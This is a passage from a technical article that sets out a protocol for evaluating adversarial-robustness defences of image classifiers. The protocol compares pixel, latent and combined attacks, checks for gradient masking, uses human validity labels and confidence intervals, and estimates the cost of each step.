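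The rank correlations show that L-infinity training usually helps against other distortions compared with no defence, and that the order of the best defences can change from one test to the next. They leave open the main question of whether the top defences on RobustBench would keep their order under a valid on-manifold attack. *Position* (2024) lists a related open problem for defences, which is whether generative models could learn the space of realistic attacks in place of a hand-chosen distance.

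## An evaluation protocol that separates the defences

An evaluator can assemble the missing test mostly from published parts, in the seven steps below. Any part that the last column labels an inference follows from experiments described earlier, but none of the benchmarks above includes it.

| Step | What the evaluator does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States what the attacker can change | Published practice; setting the latent budget with human labels is an inference |
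| 2 | Uses one set of test images and records accuracy on originals and reconstructions | Published practice, though few studies do both |
| 3 | Runs a pixel attack, a latent attack, both combined, and random latent moves of equal size | Published attacks; running all four side by side is an inference |
| 4 | Adapts each attack to the defence, checks for gradient masking and reports curves | Published practice for pixels; the extension to latent codes is an inference |
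| 5 | Has people label attacked images blind, mixed with unattacked reconstructions | Published practice for labels; the use of reconstructions is an inference |
| 6 | Repeats the latent tests with a generator that no defence was trained on | An inference from general advice on testing |
| 7 | Compares rankings with confidence intervals | Standard statistics |

### What the attacker can change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities. In this protocol, the attacker tries to cause any wrong answer and knows everything about the defence except the random numbers it draws while classifying. On ImageNet this goal is too easy, because mistaking one breed of dog for another would count. Evaluators can merge similar classes or make the attacker aim for a randomly chosen wrong class.

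Let $G(z)$ be the reconstruction of a test image. The three attacks then search these images:

$$\text{pixel: } G(z)+\delta \qquad \text{latent: } G(z+\zeta) \qquad \text{combined: } G(z+\zeta)+\delta$$

No entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$, and no entry of $\zeta$ may exceed the latent budget $\eta$. All three attacks start from the same picture, so a difference between their scores can't come from the starting point. A further pixel attack on the original photograph gives a score that readers can compare with RobustBench scores.

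Human labels can help set $\eta$, which has no natural unit. The evaluator decodes random latent moves of increasing size, shows people the resulting images, and sets $\eta$ to the largest size at which people keep the original label on, say, 95% of images. An attacker's moves may change human labels more often than random moves of the same size, so people still have to check the attacked images.

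If a defence is claimed to be robust only to pixel changes, a successful latent attack does not refute that claim. Carlini and colleagues still consider such failures worth knowing about, because they suggest that the defence has limited practical use.

### Accuracy before any attack

The evaluator picks the images in advance, commonly a thousand, and tests every model on the same ones. For each image, the evaluator records separately whether the model classifies the original and the reconstruction correctly.

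*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* shows how much the second check can matter. It used a VAE (a generator with an encoder) to reconstruct 100 CIFAR-10 test images for a classifier with a listed accuracy of 86%. The classifier got only 39 of the reconstructions right, so an attack that skipped the check would have started with 61 "successes". On handwritten digits, 99 of 100 reconstructions from the same kind of generator were classified correctly.

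The evaluator should then report two scores. One covers all the test images, so it includes each model's ordinary errors. The other covers only the images that every model classified correctly, both as originals and as reconstructions, so that no model looks robust just because its hard images were excluded.

### Four searches on the same images

The combined attack can set either the pixel change or the latent change to zero, so it includes everything the other two attacks can do. A model's true robust accuracy therefore cannot be higher under the combined attack than under the pixel or latent attack alone. If the measured accuracy is higher, the combined search was too weak. The simplest fix is to count the combined attack as successful on an image if any of the three searches fools the model.

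Testing random latent moves shows whether errors are common or turn up only in a deliberate search. For a fair comparison, the random moves have to be as large as the attacker's. If the evaluator draws each coordinate uniformly between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, a typical move is only about 58% as long as one that uses the whole budget in every coordinate, as gradient attacks often do. Choosing $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ at random for each coordinate removes this difference.

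Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random tries per image when testing pixel noise, although even that many can miss rare errors.

### Attacks that fit the defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works. Defences need to be tested with such attacks because many of them stop standard ones by gradient masking, where the gradient no longer leads the attacker to errors that still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Its adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

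They distinguish three causes, each with its own remedy:

- **The defence contains a step with no useful gradient,** such as rounding. The attacker runs the defence as it is but computes the gradient through a smooth substitute. This is the BPDA method mentioned earlier.
- **The defence uses randomness.** The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **The defence runs a long loop of computation,** in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. The attacker searches over a different set of variables that bypasses the loop.

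The third remedy matters most for defences that move an image onto a learned manifold. An ideal defence of this kind leaves images already on the manifold unchanged, so the loop no longer obstructs an attacker who searches only among those images. An adaptive attack can therefore be an on-manifold attack that uses the defence's own generator. Athalye and colleagues found on-manifold errors for Defense-GAN, a purifier for handwritten digits. However, the real purifier did not reproduce these images exactly, and a second attack, which used BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images. Against the purifier PixelDefend, BPDA cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46% to 9%.

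Several warning signs suggest that a gradient search has failed for the wrong reason:

- One large step fools the model more often than many small ones.
- Attacks without gradients, or images made to fool another model, work better than the gradient attack.
- Random tries find errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not lead to more errors.
- Even an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified.

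The second sign appeared in a CIFAR-10 defence that replaced each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. The defence kept 80% accuracy under its designers' gradient attack but only 67% on images made to fool a different model. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30% with an adapted attack.

The last sign, accuracy that stays above zero under an unbounded attack, is not always evidence of masking in latent space. An attacker who can change pixels without limit can replace a cat with a dog, so every classifier should eventually fail. But if the attack uses a separate generator for each class, even the largest latent move from a cat should still produce a cat, and a perfect classifier would never fail.

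In a latent attack, the attacker's own generator can also mask gradients, even when the defence does not. A diffusion generator runs the same network many times, and this kind of long loop makes gradients unreliable. To check for this, the evaluator runs the identical attack on an undefended classifier. If the attack fails there too, the problem is in the search or the generator.

No fixed list of attacks is enough to evaluate every defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody can automate this part of an evaluation. Plots of an attack's progress cannot replace adapting the attack to the defence. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded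 how the loss and the gradient direction changed during attacks on small classifiers of clothing images. The curves looked similar for adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first error separated the models better.

When several attacks have run, the evaluator should take the worst result for each image, not the attack with the lowest average. Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the model is still right on image $x$ under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

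$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a} c_a(x) \;\le\; \min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} c_a(x)$$

The classifier that Lin and colleagues trained on both pixel and latent attacks scored 37.86% and 37.65% under two pixel attacks. Its score was 36.66% when an image counted as correct only if the classifier got it right under both of those attacks and a third, weaker one.

### Curves instead of a single budget

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, without a fixed limit. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest such change found for image $x$, one set of results gives robust accuracy at every budget:

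$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images with } d(x) > \varepsilon}{n}$$

Images that the model gets wrong before the attack have $d(x)=0$.

Scionis and colleagues build ensembles of these attacks from a pool of gradient methods, including versions with random restarts and versions that target particular wrong classes. A greedy procedure adds attack time wherever it most reduces, per query, the gap between the ensemble and the best result of the whole pool. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model, and the ensembles use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the allocation using 17 defences and tested the ensembles on 13 others.

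Under L-infinity attacks, the largest ensemble estimated the whole curve at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13. At 8/255, the single budget that RobustBench uses, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average. The ensemble is therefore mainly useful for estimating the curve, and offers little to someone who needs only the score at 8/255.

To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under a model's curve by the area for an imaginary best defence, which on each image does as well as the best model in the comparison. The area under a curve equals the average of the distances $d(x)$, so their Defense Optimality Index for model $f$ simplifies to

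$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_x d_f(x)}{\sum_x \max_{f'} d_{f'}(x)}$$

An L-infinity-trained classifier ranks first of 20 on CIFAR-10 by this index, with 87.7%. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 is about one percentage point lower than that of two of the others, and it ranks sixteenth under L2 attacks.

The same index would work for latent attacks, with $d(x)$ as the size of the smallest latent move that causes an error. It also removes part of the problem with latent units, because multiplying all latent codes by ten multiplies every distance in the numerator and denominator by ten and leaves the index unchanged. Stretching some coordinates more than others would still change the index.

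The index weights every budget equally up to the point where the hypothetical best defence fails on all images, and by then many images may no longer show their original class. A model could therefore rank higher by keeping its answer when it should change it. The evaluator can avoid this by ending the curve at the budget where people stop giving the images their original labels.

Scionis and colleagues also warn that their pool contains only gradient attacks, so evaluations that use it will be inaccurate for defences with masked gradients. The checks for masking therefore have to come before the curves.

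### Labels from people

Raters see one image at a time, in random order, without knowing whether it was attacked or which model was the target. They choose a class, "something else" or "no clear object". *Benchmarking Generative AI Models* used a similar question for ImageNet, which has too many classes (1,000) for raters to choose from. Its raters picked from the expected class, the eight classes the classifier predicted most often, and two options for other images.

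Human participants have to be asked which class each image shows. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) mixed 50 unaltered images with 50 from each of four attacks, but asked eight participants whether each image was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the unaltered images to be original, and between 11.5% and 57.0% of the attacked images, depending on the attack. Like the ratings in *SCOOTER*, these figures measure whether people can see an edit, not whether the edit changed the image's class.

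Including unattacked reconstructions among the test images shows how much of the damage comes from the generator. If people can't recognise an unattacked reconstruction, that image should be excluded from the test for every model. No rater should see both the reconstruction and the attacked version of the same photograph, because the reconstruction would reveal what the attacked version shows.

Automatic checks can reduce the work but not replace people. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* tested two programs that flag an image as invalid when a VAE reconstructs it poorly. The programs agreed with human judgement 78% of the time. They check only whether an image belongs to the dataset at all, so a 3 that has turned into a neat 8 would pass.

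### The validity-corrected score

Suppose an attack fools a model on $F$ of $n$ images, and people keep the original label on $V$ of those $F$. The raw score and the validity-corrected score are

$$R_{\text{raw}} = 1 - \frac{F}{n} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{valid}} = 1 - \frac{V}{n}$$

Here is an invented example. A model starts with 1,000 images that it classifies correctly. The latent attack fools it on 600, and people keep the label on 70% of those, or 420. The other 180 fooling images are invalid, and the score depends on how the evaluator counts them:

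| Treatment of the 180 invalid images | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 400 / 820 | 48.8% |
| Count only the 420 valid failures | 580 / 1,000 | 58% |

Bartoldson and colleagues used the middle method for pixel attacks when they removed 727 invalid images from their benchmark. This assumes that the model would survive a valid attack on the removed images as often as it does on the rest. The 58% figure does not depend on that assumption, but it is an upper bound, because some of the 180 photographs may also have valid images nearby that fool the model.

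To find out, the evaluator needs to run a new attack on those 180, restricted to valid images. The evaluator can lower the latent budget, start from other random points, or use a generator that produces only the original class. If the new attack finds valid errors for 60 of the 180, the score falls to 52%. Stronger attacks on the 400 survivors could lower it further, even below 40%.

Repeated rounds give invalid images more chances to pass. If raters wrongly accept 5% of invalid images, ten tries on the same photograph give a 40% chance that at least one passes. New raters should therefore confirm every failure that a later round adds.

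The correction can be very large. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models*, latent searches with larger steps found an error from every starting image that a CIFAR-10 classifier had classified correctly, with each of three generators, so the raw score was always 0%. Two raters agreed that the picture still showed the original class for only 4 of 39 images from the VAE, 5 of 69 from a GAN and 37 of 87 from a diffusion model. Counting only those images as errors would give corrected scores of 90%, 93% and 57%. The classifier was surely not 90% robust. Each search stopped at the first error, valid or not, and most stopped at invalid ones, so the upper bounds for the VAE and the GAN are of little use.

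Labelling a random sample of the 400 survivors also gives an estimate of how often the model keeps its answer when the class has changed (excessive invariance).

### A second generator and a fair ranking

Carlini and colleagues advise against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it. For latent attacks, the test should also use a different generator from the one used in training, because the classifier may have learned that generator's flaws.

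The second generator should be of a different type, and the evaluator should set its latent budget in the same way as for the first. A drop in the score alone doesn't show that a defence depends on the first generator, because the second may make a stronger attack. Comparing the drop with those of other models helps to distinguish these explanations. In another invented example, a latent-trained classifier scores 50% with the first generator and 20% with the second, while a pixel-trained one scores 20% with both. The latent-trained classifier loses its whole lead, so that lead was probably specific to the first generator.

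With 1,000 images, a score near 58% has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 points either way. Since all models face the same images, the evaluator can compare them more precisely by looking only at the images where they differ. If model A survives on $b$ images where B fails, and B survives on $c$ images where A fails, the standard error of the difference in their scores is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

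With $b = 55$ and $c = 45$, A leads by 1 point, but the interval runs from about −1 to 3, so the order of the two is undecided. With more than two models, the evaluator can resample the images many times, rank the models each time and report each model's range of ranks.

The number of models limits what a comparison of rankings can show. A rank correlation of 0.35 across ten models, as in the ImageNet-UA results, has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.8, so the two tests could be strongly related or unrelated.

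### Reading the pattern of scores

"High" and "low" need a common scale, because even the best latent scores so far are far below the best pixel scores. One option is to compare a model's accuracy $a$ under an attack with two reference classifiers of the same design:

$$s = \frac{a - a_0}{a^{*} - a_0}$$

The undefended classifier has accuracy $a_0$, and a classifier trained against that attack has accuracy $a^{*}$. The reference for the second generator has to train on that generator, so it can't be one of the defences in the ranking. In the table, "high" means that the whole confidence interval for $s$ is above 0.5, and "low" means that it is all below. The threshold is a convention, and a model whose interval includes 0.5 gets neither label. Latent and combined scores are validity-corrected.

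| Pixel | Latent | Combined | Further evidence | Type of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Random latent moves rarely cause errors | Resists pixel noise only |
| Low | High | Low | Latent score stays high with the second generator | Resists meaningful changes only |
| High | High | High | Latent score stays high with the second generator | Resists both |
| High | High | Low | Latent score stays high with the second generator | Resists each kind of change alone, but not together |
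| Any | High | Any | Latent score is low with the second generator | Has learned the first generator; no evidence of wider resistance |
| Low | Low | Low | Random latent moves rarely cause errors | Resists neither |
| Any | Low | Low | Random latent moves cause errors nearly as often as the attack | Makes ordinary errors on generated images; improve accuracy first |
| Any | Any | Any | Raw latent score is low, and most failures are invalid | No verdict until a valid attack has run |
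| Any | Any | Any | Signs of gradient masking | No verdict until an adapted attack has run |

The last two rows take priority over the others. The scale sorts the classifiers as expected when applied to Lin and colleagues' scores. The classifier trained against pixel attacks scores 0.26 under the latent attack, while the one trained against both scores 0.97 under the pixel attack and 0.74 under the latent attack. This is only a partial check, because their experiment had no human labels or second generator.

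### What it costs

The time the latent attacks take depends largely on the generator. On one consumer graphics card, the GAN in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models* took 1.7 milliseconds to produce a CIFAR-10 image, and the diffusion model took 1.9 seconds. An attack with 100 steps on 1,000 images needs 100,000 generated images, which would take about three minutes with the GAN and 53 hours with the diffusion model, excluding the time for gradients. Trying 10,000 random moves for each of the 1,000 images would take about five hours with the GAN and seven months with the diffusion model. With a diffusion model, a few hundred random moves on a subset of images is more realistic.

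Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence does not become more robust because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one, so an evaluation should not credit a defence for slowing attacks down.

At the rates in *SCOOTER*, an 18-minute session of 106 images at £9 an hour, one human judgement costs about 2.5 pence. Five judgements each on 600 attacked images and 300 reconstructions would cost about £115, or £2,300 for ten models and two generators. These totals leave out platform fees, the cost of excluded participants, and labels for the combined attack. To reduce the cost, an evaluator can label only a random third of the fooling images. In the invented example, this widens the interval around 58% from ±3.1 points to ±4.4.

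For pixel attacks, Scionis and colleagues describe a way to stop an evaluation early. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new defence is already below an established one after 4,000 queries, the remaining 8,000 cannot raise it above the established defence's current curve. A better attack could also lower that established curve. The method fails once people have labelled the images, because removing invalid failures raises a curve.

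Adapting the attacks probably takes the most work, and it requires experts. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who examined the 2018 conference defences spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than attacking them. Defenders who publish their code and trained models spare evaluators most of that rebuilding.

### Questions the scores leave open

Every score remains an upper bound on the defence's true robustness. Carlini and colleagues say a useless defence could pass every item on their own checklist, and the same is true of these seven steps. A verdict of "resists both" means that these attacks failed, and someone should retest the defence when better attacks or generators appear.

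Two generators can also miss the same kinds of picture if their training photographs lack them. Hand-written transformations and newly collected photographs can cover some of these kinds, but neither searches the data manifold.

The decision table also doesn't show why a model behaves as it does. The models on a leaderboard differ in architecture, size and training data as well as in their defence. To attribute a latent score to L-infinity training, an evaluator needs pairs of models that differ only in that training. For the largest entries, nobody may want to pay to train the undefended version.
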